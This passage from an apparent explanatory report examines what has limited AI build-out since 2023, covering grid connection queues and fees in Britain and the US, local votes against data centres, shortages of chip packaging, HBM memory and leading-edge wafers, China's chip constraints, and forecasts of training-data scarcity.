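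An analyst quoted in a *Register* article that SoylentNews (2026) reproduces says serious developers add to the problem by applying in several locations for a single campus and building wherever they get approval first. Suppose ten developers each need one site, and engineers can study ten applications a year. If each developer applies once, they all get answers within a year. If each applies at three sites, the studies take three years. If only one developer cuts back to one application, it still waits behind the others' 27 and has one chance of approval instead of three.

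This fits the broad definition of a coordination failure, since all ten developers would gain if they could commit to applying once each. But a developer who knew that everyone else would apply once would still do better by applying three times, so only a price or an enforceable rule can shorten the queue.

Speculative places in the grid connection queue delay real projects because network companies have to plan for them. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Ofgem Proposes New Commitment Fee To Tackle Battery Storage Queue Oversubscription* (2026) explains that NESO and the owners of the transmission lines must invest on the assumption that every project with a confirmed place may connect. If a local network can add 1 GW a year and 10 GW of projects are ahead of a developer, the developer may get a connection date ten years away, even if 8 GW of those projects will never be built.

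### Putting a price on a place

In response, Ofgem has proposed a commitment fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt for data centres above 40 MW. A developer would have to secure the money when it accepted a connection offer. It would get the money back when the site began to draw power, and lose it if the project dropped out. Ofgem would also ask for evidence, at set stages, of a credible customer, sufficient finance and orders for electrical equipment with long delivery times.

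An invented case shows the effect on a speculator. A landowner applies for a 100 MW connection at a cost of £100,000, and will make £20 million if a data-centre company buys the site. Let p be the chance of finding a buyer. Without a fee, holding the place pays as long as p is above 0.5%. With the lowest proposed fee, the landowner also loses £23.75 million if no buyer appears, so holding it pays only if

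20p − 23.75(1 − p) − 0.1 > 0, or p > 55%

The fee costs a committed developer much less because it is refunded. Ofgem modelled a hypothetical 100 MW project due to connect in 2029 and found that the lowest fee would reduce its net present value (the value today of its future cash flows) from £210 million to £205 million. The cost rises with the wait because the deposit earns nothing. For a connection in 2035, the highest fee would reduce the value from £127 million to £84 million. Viable projects in the most congested places would therefore lose the most value, often because of delays they did not cause. Ofgem replies that these projects would also benefit as speculators left the queue.

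Precedents offer little guidance. Texas set a figure of $50,000 per megawatt, and Spain set one of €40,000. Ofgem understands that Spain's has had a limited effect on the queue there. The lowest British fee would be about $319,000. In Mondaq's *Pay To Stay* (2026), lawyers predict an "outright cull" and question whether viable projects will survive it. They also see a possible loophole, because data centres that connect through independent network operators currently appear to be exempt. Ofgem planned to decide later in 2026.

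### New American rules for large loads

On 18 June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, ordered six regional grid operators either to justify their rules for large new users or to propose better ones. The orders stopped short of what the Trump administration had wanted (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). But Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate solutions to any operator that failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

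All six grid operators have now filed proposals, but FERC has not yet ruled on them. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares the proposals.

| Grid operator | Area | Main proposals for large users |
|---|---|---|
| PJM | Midwest to East Coast | One 12-month study of new users and new generators together; earlier connection for users that can cut back |
| SPP | Great Plains | A cap on the upgrade costs that other customers share; an interim service of up to seven years |
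| MISO | Midwest to Gulf Coast | Standard contracts to recover upgrade costs; a public dashboard |
| NYISO | New York | Separate tiers for firm service, interruptible service and no withdrawal from the grid |
| CAISO | California | Local utilities stay in charge; an interim flexible connection |
| ISO-NE | New England | Users that want firm service must bring new power supply; an exit fee |

Most of the proposals try to keep other customers from paying for equipment built for a data centre. SPP would let the region share upgrade costs of at most $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million per connection point, whichever is less. A 500 MW data centre would reach the $25 million limit, or $50,000 per megawatt, and pay for the rest of its upgrades over as long as 40 years. These terms protect households, and they also protect a network company that builds a line for one customer if that customer changes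 its mind. A drawback of New England's proposal is that a developer that wants firm service may have to queue for turbines as well as for the grid.

The rules are harder to agree on when supply runs short. PJM expects a shortfall from 2027 and wanted large new users to arrange their own supply or be the first to lose power in an emergency. In October, FERC rejected most of that plan, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM kept its registry of large users. FERC commissioner David Rosner thinks data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but said state regulators have to make that rule (Fox 32 Chicago, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*).

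### What voters have refused

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance and two other Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 MW, while Piqua, Urbana and three others banned all data centres, as Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*.

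The main objections concern electricity bills, water and pollution. Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, said that people he met while canvassing almost always raised utility bills and data centres. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites a group opposed to data centres, which says the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. If that is roughly right, advertising did very little to win consent.

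Some reports overstate what the votes stopped. Mother Jones describes every community except Harwood as having banned construction or halted all planned sites. The National Law Review finds many of the measures narrower, with some applying only above 25 MW and others lasting only 180 days. Some were advisory, and state law often protects projects that already have their approvals. At least six places did vote to ban construction and halt all planned projects, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), and one in Kansas passed a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

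The trackers also do not count megawatts, so the votes are better evidence of hostility than of lost capacity. A 25 MW limit excludes every site of the kind AI developers now want, but a developer can try another town. GE Vernova is supplying nearly 8 GW of turbines for a single project in Ohio, about 300 times that limit, and Strazik says the project is going ahead. Moving still causes delay, because the developer needs a new application and a new study.

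State governments could have a much larger effect. Oregon has paused certain permits for new and expanded data centres. Democrats who campaigned partly on a construction pause won the governorships of Texas and Georgia, and Texas accounts for about a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due by 2030 (The Free Press Journal, *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*). Analysts there expect tighter regulation rather than broad bans. Siemens Energy's executives do not think the elections will slow turbine orders (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). Their company has an interest in strong turbine demand, but they would also be among the first to see cancellations.

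### Ways round the grid

A developer that cannot wait for the grid can generate its own electricity. Crusoe, which builds AI data centres, ordered 13 turbines derived from aircraft engines, with a total output of 650 MW. Others have put more than 100 small turbines of various makes on a single site. The cash.ch article gives current American prices:

| Turbine | Price per megawatt |
|---|---|
| New | $2–2.5 million |
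| Used, well maintained | $1.5–1.7 million |
| Refurbished | About $1.3 million |
| Two small used machines (14.5 MW each) | $430,000 |

New turbines for a 500 MW site would cost $1–1.25 billion. Ofgem puts the average cost of a data centre at £9.5 million per megawatt, or about $12.8 million, so turbines would add only 16–20% to that cost. A company that expects to fill its data centre with paying customers might pay that to open two or three years sooner.

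Availability is the tighter limit. The used market is already stretched and has few machines in reserve, so an analyst at the energy research firm Enverus doubts that it can make up much of the delay. On-site generation also needs public consent. Local groups in Memphis fought the xAI data centre over pollution and a lack of public oversight. PJM also wants to limit how much customers can subtract from their grid demand for on-site generation. A 500 MW data centre with its own 500 MW power station could subtract only 50 MW.

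Most grids have spare capacity except at a few busy times, so an operator can connect a data centre sooner, and with less equipment, if the data centre agrees to cut back at those times. In an opinion piece, *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives* (2026), the engineer Shalin Savalia argues that customers that can do this will get power faster. PJM's proposed services would require a customer to reduce its use within five minutes of an instruction. The first failure would bring a 120-day suspension, and a second would end the service.

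Batteries can keep the computers running during a cut in grid power, but longer cuts require more storage and cost more. A 500 MW data centre would need 2,000 megawatt-hours of storage to run for four hours, which would cost $400 million at an assumed $200 per kilowatt-hour. If it has generators that start within five minutes, it needs only about 42 megawatt-hours, costing about $8 million.

The alternative is to let the computers stop, which wastes expensive equipment. Ofgem uses a cost of capital of 10.95% a year. On £9.5 million per megawatt, that comes to about £1.04 million a year, or £119 (roughly $160) for every hour a megawatt of data centre stands idle. SPP has proposed a service that would shut customers off whenever the local price of power rose above $25 per megawatt-hour. For a busy data centre, electricity at several times that price would still be cheaper than stopping. Interruptible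 service suits AI developers better if the cuts are rare, or if the developers can postpone work such as experiments.

### How much of the delay is physical

Long lead times cause shortages when demand is unexpected, since anyone who knows they will need a turbine in six years can order it today. In 2021, when turbines took two years to arrive, hardly any data-centre developers were buying them. Investors can't recover the years since then by agreeing now, so the physical view is strong for new large turbines until about 2031. After that, supply will depend increasingly on how much the manufacturers choose to build, and they are cautious in much the same way as the memory makers.

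PJM attributes connection delays partly to the process itself, citing duplicated studies and speculative requests, and thinks it can halve the time. Ofgem says an earlier reform of Britain's connection queue brought forward about 7.8 GW of projects by an average of six years, and it expects a similar effect on data centres. Six years is three-quarters of the longest wait that data centres now face, though this comparison somewhat overstates the reform's effect because the projects brought forward were the ones most ready to proceed.

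The data-centre company Telehouse pointed out in response to Ofgem's plan that clearing the connection queue does not build substations. NESO has cut Britain's wider queue from more than 700 GW to 283 GW, yet 210 of the 340 projects with protected connection dates face a change of date or connection point (Anthony at GridteamAI (2026), in *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip*). High electricity prices might also stop some British projects that do get a connection. Very large business users in Britain paid 21.76p per kilowatt-hour in late 2025, about twice the median of 14 European countries, and Anthony thinks these prices are the best single explanation for how little developers have built.

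Public bodies also have trouble coordinating with one another. FERC approves the rules for transmission, while American states decide where data centres may go, what households pay and who loses power first. PJM can foresee a shortage but lacks the authority to decide who should bear it. The economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive argue that the regional grid operators are neither independent nor disinterested, according to Mondaq's *"Large Loads"—Meaning Data Centers—Won't Wait*. The operators developed when electricity demand was barely growing, and later accumulated a queue of renewable projects larger than all existing generation. Makholm and Olive expect data centres to keep finding ways around them, through off-grid power and projects such as the restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island.

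Local refusal comes mostly from conflicting interests. A household that expects higher bills and no benefit from a data centre has good reason to vote against it, however well the utilities and developers cooperate. Rules that make data centres pay for their own grid upgrades would address part of that complaint, but not a town's worries about its water.

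## Which shortages have held AI back since 2023

Since 2023, people in the industry have blamed shortages of advanced packaging, memory, leading-edge logic chips, buildings and electricity for holding AI back. Each company knows best what it lacks itself, so determining which input was the bottleneck at a given time requires evidence about the whole industry. Long waits for turbines and substations do not prove that it was electricity, because an input can be slow to arrive and still be less scarce than another.

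### Signs of a bottleneck

Idle stock is the most direct sign of which input is the bottleneck, because the other inputs pile up. If electricity is short, chips sit in warehouses, and if memory is short, finished logic dies go unused. But stock can also pile up for unrelated reasons. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites, and was probably waiting for permission to sell them in China. Those chips contained enough memory for about 340,000 of the newer B300s.

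The price of a scarce input should also rise faster than the prices of other inputs, but TSMC's prices and HBM prices don't follow scarcity closely. TSMC avoids sudden increases, and memory makers renegotiate HBM contracts only periodically.

Rents for installed chips move faster. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, published by SemiAnalysis, found that rents were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old. They asked every specialist chip-rental company they knew for a small cluster and found nothing free. An installed chip already has power and a building, so its rent rises whichever input is scarce. The price of uninstalled chips would be more useful for identifying the shortage, because it should fall while rents rise if buildings or power are the limit.

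A supplier that has sold out may be facing a real shortage or may only have duplicate orders. Advance payments are better evidence of a shortage because they cost the buyer money. Customers of the memory maker SK hynix have reportedly offered to pay for production lines and for extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. A company would be unlikely to finance memory for a data centre it did not expect to be able to power. These offers are evidence of the bottleneck that buyers expect in a few years, which may differ from the present one.

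### How Epoch AI estimates who uses what

Companies do not publish how much packaging or memory goes into their AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates the world's quarterly supply of each component and how much of it Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used.

The supply of logic wafers can be estimated from the revenue TSMC reports for each generation of chips. In the fourth quarter of 2025, it earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers. At an estimated $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. Epoch assumes that TSMC makes 90% of the world's supply, so the world total is about 445,000.

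TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch takes analysts' figures for the end of each year and assumes steady growth in between. For HBM, it estimates the size of the whole market by dividing one maker's revenue by its market share, then checks the results against Micron's estimates of $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025.

On the demand side, Epoch starts from the number of chips each designer sold, which it mostly infers from revenue. It adds chips in stock and chips that export rules made unsaleable, then moves everything back 8 to 10 weeks to the time when the factories used the components. The last step converts chips into components and allows for failures. As an invented example, if 15 chips fit on a packaging wafer and 90% of them work, a million working chips need

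1,000,000 ÷ (15 × 0.9) ≈ 74,000 wafers

A packaging failure also destroys the logic and memory chips in the package, so low packaging yields make logic, memory and packaging capacity scarcer.

Many of these figures are uncertain, so Epoch repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from plausible ranges. It considers the annual results more reliable than the quarterly ones. Its estimate of Nvidia's packaging use in 2025, about 377,000 wafers, is close to other analysts' figures, and its counts of 3-nanometre wafers are 4–13% higher than SemiAnalysis's. These comparisons give Epoch's estimates some support, but analysts often rely on the same company accounts and industry reports, so their figures are not fully independent.

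### Packaging, then memory

Epoch's estimates begin in 2024, when TSMC was already expanding its packaging capacity fast. TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later, and the four designers still used almost all of it.

| Quarter | Four designers' share of CoWoS | Four designers' share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
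| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

The packaging shortage eased in the second quarter of 2025, when the share fell to 83%. Stocks of CoWoS-S, the simpler version, built up in the middle of the year, but CoWoS-L, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips need, stayed tight. Total packaging capacity therefore didn't reveal the shortage that mattered most to Nvidia, the largest buyer.

The four designers' share of HBM purchases rose mainly because other buyers bought less. Epoch estimates that the whole HBM market shrank from $7.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $6.5 billion in the next. The four designers' purchases therefore grew only from about $4.8 billion to $5.5 billion, while everyone else's fell from about $2.7 billion to $0.9 billion. Much of that fall came from Chinese companies, which had stockpiled HBM before American export controls took effect at the end of December 2024.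 Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that month. The loss of those buyers left more memory for American designers, so their share rose just as the pressure on them eased.

By the end of 2025, the designers were buying about $10.9 billion of HBM a quarter, nearly twice as much as at the start of the year, and there were few other buyers left to outbid. Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled over the year while the market only doubled, largely because each B300 uses so much. The 97% figure may be a little high, since Epoch assigns most of Nvidia's unfinished year-end stock to that quarter. But SK hynix and Micron had also sold out for the year, which also suggests that HBM was scarce.

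Logic wafers were much easier to get, since AI companies could outbid phone and PC makers for them. Epoch AI's explorer puts the four designers' share of leading-edge wafers at about 11% in both 2024 and 2025, while its detailed method gives 7% for 2024 and 10% for 2025. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four designers used for AI chips.

### Why logic tightened in 2026

SemiAnalysis estimated in March 2026 that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output that year, far more than Epoch's 11%, partly because the two define AI's share differently. Epoch counts only AI processors and combines the 3- and 5-nanometre generations, while SemiAnalysis counts only 3-nanometre wafers and includes the conventional processors and networking chips in AI servers.

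Most of the change is real, though, because several designers moved to the same generation almost at once. Nvidia's Blackwell uses a version of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, while its successor, Rubin, and the processor that runs alongside it use 3-nanometre. Google's latest chips, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350 also moved to 3-nanometre. Each designer had good reason to choose the best available process, but together they created a surge in demand that TSMC had not invested enough to meet.

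TSMC could not respond by ordering more machines, because it had no clean rooms to put them in. According to Chiam and colleagues, it was sending some manufacturing steps to other fabs to free space. They expected its 3-nanometre lines to run above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026, and thought TSMC would not be able to fully meet demand for two years.

The packaging shortage was easing in March, apparently as TSMC had planned. Extra packaging lines are useless without dies to package, so TSMC sized its CoWoS expansion to the 3-nanometre wafers it expected to produce. Toolmakers and factory owners also held back because of what they expected from each other, but TSMC both makes the dies and packages them, and it knows its own plans. Its restraint on packaging was therefore good coordination inside one company.

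The same reasoning is harder between companies. ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США*, which draws on *The Register*, lists scarce memory among the factors TSMC considers when planning new capacity. If memory makers also limit their plans to match the logic chips they expect TSMC to supply, each side's caution can justify the other's. Nothing public shows how much weight either side gives the other's forecasts.

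### Several shortages at once

By the summer, packaging was scarce again. Wei said in July that CoWoS capacity was still extremely tight, and outside packaging companies were already expanding to take some of the work (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) described orders moving to other foundries and to testing companies. In September, capacity was short for 3-nanometre chips, 2-nanometre chips and CoWoS, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026).

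The packaging shortage may have returned partly because TSMC planned packaging capacity to match logic capacity. That left little slack if its forecasts were too low, and they kept rising. Any extra wafers its fabs produced needed packaging it had not planned for. Newer chips also occupy the lines for longer. Rubin could take up to seven times as long to test as Hopper, according to Tom's Hardware.

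Prices in late 2026 suggest that memory was the scarcest component. Phone makers' memory costs had risen about 350% from the previous year, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). GE Vernova's gas turbine prices were rising 10–20% a year. TSMC was reportedly considering increases of up to 20% for CoWoS and 5–10% for advanced wafers, with premiums that could raise some costs by 25% for customers who wanted more than their allocation. But TSMC chooses to raise prices slowly, so prices exaggerate how much scarcer memory was than logic.

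Forward sales also suggest that memory was in very short supply. Samsung had sold almost 80% of its 2027 memory output, with about 70% under five-year contracts, according to a South Korean securities firm cited by Engadget. SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said in July that he expected 2027 to be the worst year for supply in the industry's history. His company sells memory, so he has an interest in predicting a shortage, but customers who sign five-year contracts are committing their own money based on the same forecast.

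Meanwhile, TSMC was contracting out some packaging work for later years. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, agreed in October to make interposers for CoWoS under a five-year, $2 billion contract. Production will expand in the first half of 2028, and interposers are only one part of the package, so the deal will not relieve the present shortage.

Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said on 3 November that wafers, substrates (the bases on which packages sit), packaging and memory all had to expand, and that expanding only one would not be enough, according to 聯合新聞網. AMD buys all four, so she is better informed than a supplier of only one. Her account also fits the minimum rule. If memory supports 7.0 GW of chips, packaging 7.2 and logic 7.4, then doubling memory would raise output by less than 3%. Finding a single bottleneck matters less when several inputs are almost equally scarce, which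 tends to happen when suppliers plan around one another.

Reports differ on whether TSMC forecast a worse shortage in 2027. 박 attributes this forecast to the October earnings call, but ServerNews said the company had avoided saying directly whether the wafer shortage would worsen. Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, told a government meeting in Taiwan on 23 November that short-term swings had not changed the industry's growth. DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心* (2026) reported that advanced capacity was still short.

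### Two executives, two bottlenecks

In late 2025, the podcast host Brad Gerstner asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman whether they agreed with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that there was no chance of a glut of computing power in the next two to three years. Nadella replied that his problem was power, and the speed of building close to it. According to Tom's Hardware, he said a company in that position might have chips in inventory that it "can't plug in". TechRadar quotes him as saying he lacked "warm shells to plug into", meaning finished buildings with power and cooling ready for servers.

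In January 2026, an analyst asked C.C. Wei whether TSMC considered electricity supply when planning its capacity. According to TSMC's transcript, Wei said he had asked the cloud companies about power, and they told him that they had planned for it five or six years earlier, that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck, and that he should not worry about anything else. He said he had also checked on turbines, racks and cooling systems, and thought everything was going well.

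Neither man was a neutral source. Nadella had to explain idle chips on a programme about whether AI companies were overbuilding, and a lack of buildings is a more reassuring explanation than a lack of customers. Wei was repeating what buyers had told him, and a cloud company that wants TSMC to build more fabs has no reason to dwell on its own power problems. The buyers' plans from 2020 or 2021 also can't have allowed for everything that followed ChatGPT, and probably covered the sites they already had.

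Both accounts can still be accurate, because chips and buildings belong to particular companies. Suppose company A has chips for 3 GW but buildings and power for only 2 GW, while company B has chips for 2 GW and buildings and power for 4 GW. Company A is then short of buildings and power, while company B is short of chips.

| | Chips (GW) | Powered buildings (GW) | Running (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
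| Company A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Company B | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 4 |

A's chief executive says that power is the bottleneck, and B's says that chips are. Together, the two companies have 5 GW of chips and 6 GW of power, so chips are scarcer overall. But only 4 GW of chips are running, because A has 1 GW that it can't power. If A sold or lent those chips to B, output would rise to 5 GW without anyone building anything, but competition discourages A from helping a rival. The loss of this 1 GW is a coordination failure, though a different one from the reluctance to build.

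Nadella and Wei were also talking about different periods. Nadella needed buildings immediately, while Wei was planning fabs that would add most of their output in 2028 and 2029. A company can be short of finished buildings in one year and short of chips in the next, once the buildings open.

Wei's emphasis shifted during 2026. In June, he told a news conference after TSMC's annual meeting, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). DIGITIMES's headline on the event listed electricity and chip capacity as the main bottlenecks. According to a report from that month cited by ServerNews, builders had started only half of the American data centres due to open in 2026. Even the fastest large sites take well over six months to build, so most of the other half must have failed to open that year. In October, a large Oracle data centre in Wisconsin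 met resistance to its grid connection. Even after allowing for such delays, TSMC judged that demand exceeded its supply. This suggests that chips remained the tighter limit overall, while power was the limit at many individual sites.

### From AI memory to phones

The shortage of AI memory has affected markets outside AI more than the other shortages have. Memory makers already give up about three bits of ordinary DRAM for each bit of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and SemiAnalysis expects them to give up nearly four with the latest generation, HBM4. A Samsung executive told Reuters that HBM could make up nearly 30% of DRAM production in 2027, up from 20% in 2026.

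AI servers use a lot of ordinary memory too. In Nvidia's newest racks, each conventional processor has 1,536 gigabytes, three times as much as in the previous design. Engadget reports a projection that AI data centres will take roughly 70% of the world's DRAM in 2026, so phone and PC makers are competing for the rest.

Phone shipments fell 22% from a year earlier in the third quarter of 2026, to 255.3 million, the largest fall IDC has recorded in any quarter. Omdia estimates a 20% fall, after a 6% fall in the second quarter, according to Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments shrink 20% in Q3/2026 as memory crisis reshapes competition*. Counterpoint also estimates 20%, according to The Indian Express' *Global smartphone shipments record worst third quarter in 14 years* (2026). IDC expects no recovery before 2028. PC makers face the same costs, and AMD is planning for a double-digit percentage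 fall in PC shipments in 2027.

High prices for ordinary memory also limit how far the shortage can spread. Suppose a wafer yields 3 units of ordinary memory or 1 of HBM. If ordinary memory sells for $1 a unit, HBM has to sell for more than $3 to be worth making instead (ignoring differences in cost). If ordinary memory rises to $3, HBM has to sell for more than $9. By March, profit margins on ordinary memory had come close to those on HBM or even passed them, because HBM makers were still selling at prices agreed earlier. AI companies will therefore probably have to pay more to persuade memory makers to convert further lines.

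Weaker phone sales free some memory. SemiAnalysis calculated that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free about 27.7 billion gigabits in a year, equal to nearly 80% of the bits of HBM demanded in 2026. But one bit of HBM takes as much wafer capacity as about three bits of ordinary memory, so the freed wafers would supply only about 27% of HBM demand, or 20% at HBM4's higher ratio. The memory makers had probably also planned for consumer sales to fall by 10–15%, so only a larger fall would free more memory than they expected. The third-quarter drop in phone sales was larger, but IDC notes that some phone makers raised their production plans despite weak sales because they expect parts to be scarcer in 2027.

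Processor capacity is the last link in the chain and has the weakest evidence. In March, SemiAnalysis expected phone makers to use 437,000 of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and thought weak sales might release some of them. Even 5% of the 437,000 would be enough for about 100,000 more Rubin chips or 300,000 more of Google's TPU v7. But TSMC's smartphone revenue rose 10% from the second quarter to the third, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026). Some of that rise is seasonal, because new phones usually arrive in the autumn, but it gives little sign that phone makers have released much capacity.

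The reason is probably that sales fell most for cheap phones. Xiaomi's shipments fell by more than 30%, and OPPO's and vivo's by more than 20%, while Samsung's fell by 3%. Memory is a large part of the cost of a cheap phone, and cheap phones rarely use 3-nanometre processors. Wei said in January that TSMC supplied mostly high-end phones, whose buyers were less sensitive to memory prices. The memory shortage therefore mainly hurts phone makers that don't use the manufacturing capacity AI companies need. More 3-nanometre capacity will become available as expensive phones move to 2-nanometre chips, a change their makers had partly planned anyway.

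### China's shortage of chips

In China, AI chips are scarce and power is plentiful, the reverse of conditions at many American sites. China builds power stations and transmission lines quickly, but American export controls have cut it off from the best AI chips, HBM and the tools for making advanced logic chips. Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, relies on manufacturing processes comparable to TSMC's 5- to 7-nanometre generations.

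Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese memory makers expand. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from almost 3 times to 9 times. When memory limits how many chips each company can make, its total output is the product of the two, so the overall gap in 2028 is

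11 × 9 ≈ 99 times

In 2026 it is roughly 200 times. Epoch also considers a scenario in which Huawei smuggles in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028. Huawei would then have about as much memory as Nvidia but produce only about 11% as much computing power, because chip design and manufacture would be the tighter limit. Huawei hopes to improve its chips by stacking logic vertically, but the first chip built this way will not arrive until 2030.

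Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives an idea of the result. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that its computing equipment draws 170 megawatts and has the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent before cooling, compared with about 1.75 kilowatts for a real H100 with cooling included. By early 2028, Epoch expects the site to draw 351 megawatts and match 141,000 H100s, which would be even less efficient. A developer short of good chips may have little choice but to accept this inefficiency, though one short of electricity would not. Horinger has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

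China also has difficulty with software. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese AI chips as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years whenever they can get them.

The controls took time to have an effect. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks of an older type of HBM, so the 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped in December 2024 could have equipped about 1.75 million of these chips, if buyers used the stacks that way. Controls also wasted components that were scarce elsewhere. In 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 chips, a model it had made for China, after Washington restricted their sale. Epoch estimates that the write-off covered 600,000–700,000 chips, many of which had been packaged when packaging capacity was scarcest.

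Loosening the export rules would relieve China's shortage quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, and argues against allowing the sales. Those chips would use as much memory as about 1.5 million B300s, so supply to American buyers would fall unless the H200s came from existing stock. They would not use any 3-nanometre wafers, because the H200 is made with an older process.

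Ben Thompson of Stratechery favours selling Nvidia's chips to China, and even letting Chinese companies buy from TSMC, because a China that depended on Taiwanese factories would have less reason to attack them. He would still ban sales of chipmaking tools. Supporters and opponents of chip sales to China largely agree about the bottleneck, though they disagree about security. Even if Chinese investors coordinated perfectly, they could still be short of AI chips, because foreign law restricts supply and their suppliers have yet to master the necessary technology.

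## Whether training data is scarce in the same way

Copies of training data cost almost nothing, so a thousand developers can train models on the same encyclopedia at once, whereas a stack of memory sold to one buyer is unavailable to the others. Developers can still run short of good text their models have not learned from, permission to use existing text, and tasks whose answers a computer can check.

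### Forecasts of when text would run out

Larger models need more text. A widely used rule is to train a model on about 20 tokens (pieces of words, averaging 0.8 of an English word) per parameter. Under this rule, a developer who uses 100 times as much computation needs about ten times as much text, while the web probably grows by less than 10% a year.

Researchers at Epoch AI made the best-known forecasts of when the two would collide. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, expected developers to use up high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, moved the most likely date for usable public text to 2028, with an 80% confidence interval of 2026 to 2032. A simplified version of their arithmetic starts from the size of the searchable web:

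250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Their full calculation, which allows for uncertainty in each figure, gives 510 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues judged that only 10–40% of web text is good enough to train on, but that a model can usefully read the same text several times. Keeping a fifth of the text and counting it three times gives 306 trillion, close to their estimate of 300 trillion. The largest training sets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens, and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. After four more years of that growth, they would hold

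10 trillion × 2.4⁴ ≈ 330 trillion tokens

The date moved because researchers had learned to use text better. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to train better models than collections of books and papers, which made the stock of good text about five times larger. Training on the same text several times multiplied the effective stock by another two to five. But new sources delay the limit only briefly when demand grows this fast. Doubling the stock would delay it by less than ten months. Even adding every social media post and private message, which would raise serious privacy and legal problems, would delay it by about a year and a half.

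Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that the leading developers no longer publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders cannot easily check the forecast. Some insiders think developers have already reached the limit. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever has said, "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more."

### Rewritten text, video and pictures

One response is to train on text written by AI models. When each model trains on the output of the one before it, successive models gradually lose the rarer features of human writing. Mixing in real text prevents this. According to Stanford HAI, mixtures of real and synthetic text can speed up training five- to tenfold, but the finished models have been no better than those trained on real text alone.

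Rewriting human documents has worked better than inventing new ones. *BeyondWeb* (2025) found that simple summaries of existing text were nearly as useful for training as a much more expensive method in which a model writes new text, and that better rewriting could take models past the "data wall". Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, tested how far rewriting could stretch a small supply. They gave three small models a tenth of the text that the 20-token rule recommends. Another model rewrote each document, either in different words or in another form, such as questions and answers. They rewarded the rewriter for good prose, faithfulness to the source and text that the small model had not yet absorbed. When the small model stopped improving, they retrained the rewriter and produced a new batch.

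Rewritten text substituted for 3.4 to 5.2 times as much original text as repeated text did. The two larger of the three models tested did better than models trained on the same amount of fresh human text. But all three had 2 billion parameters or fewer, while the largest models with published sizes have about a trillion. Rewriting also takes computing time, so a developer short of text can relieve the shortage only by using more chips.

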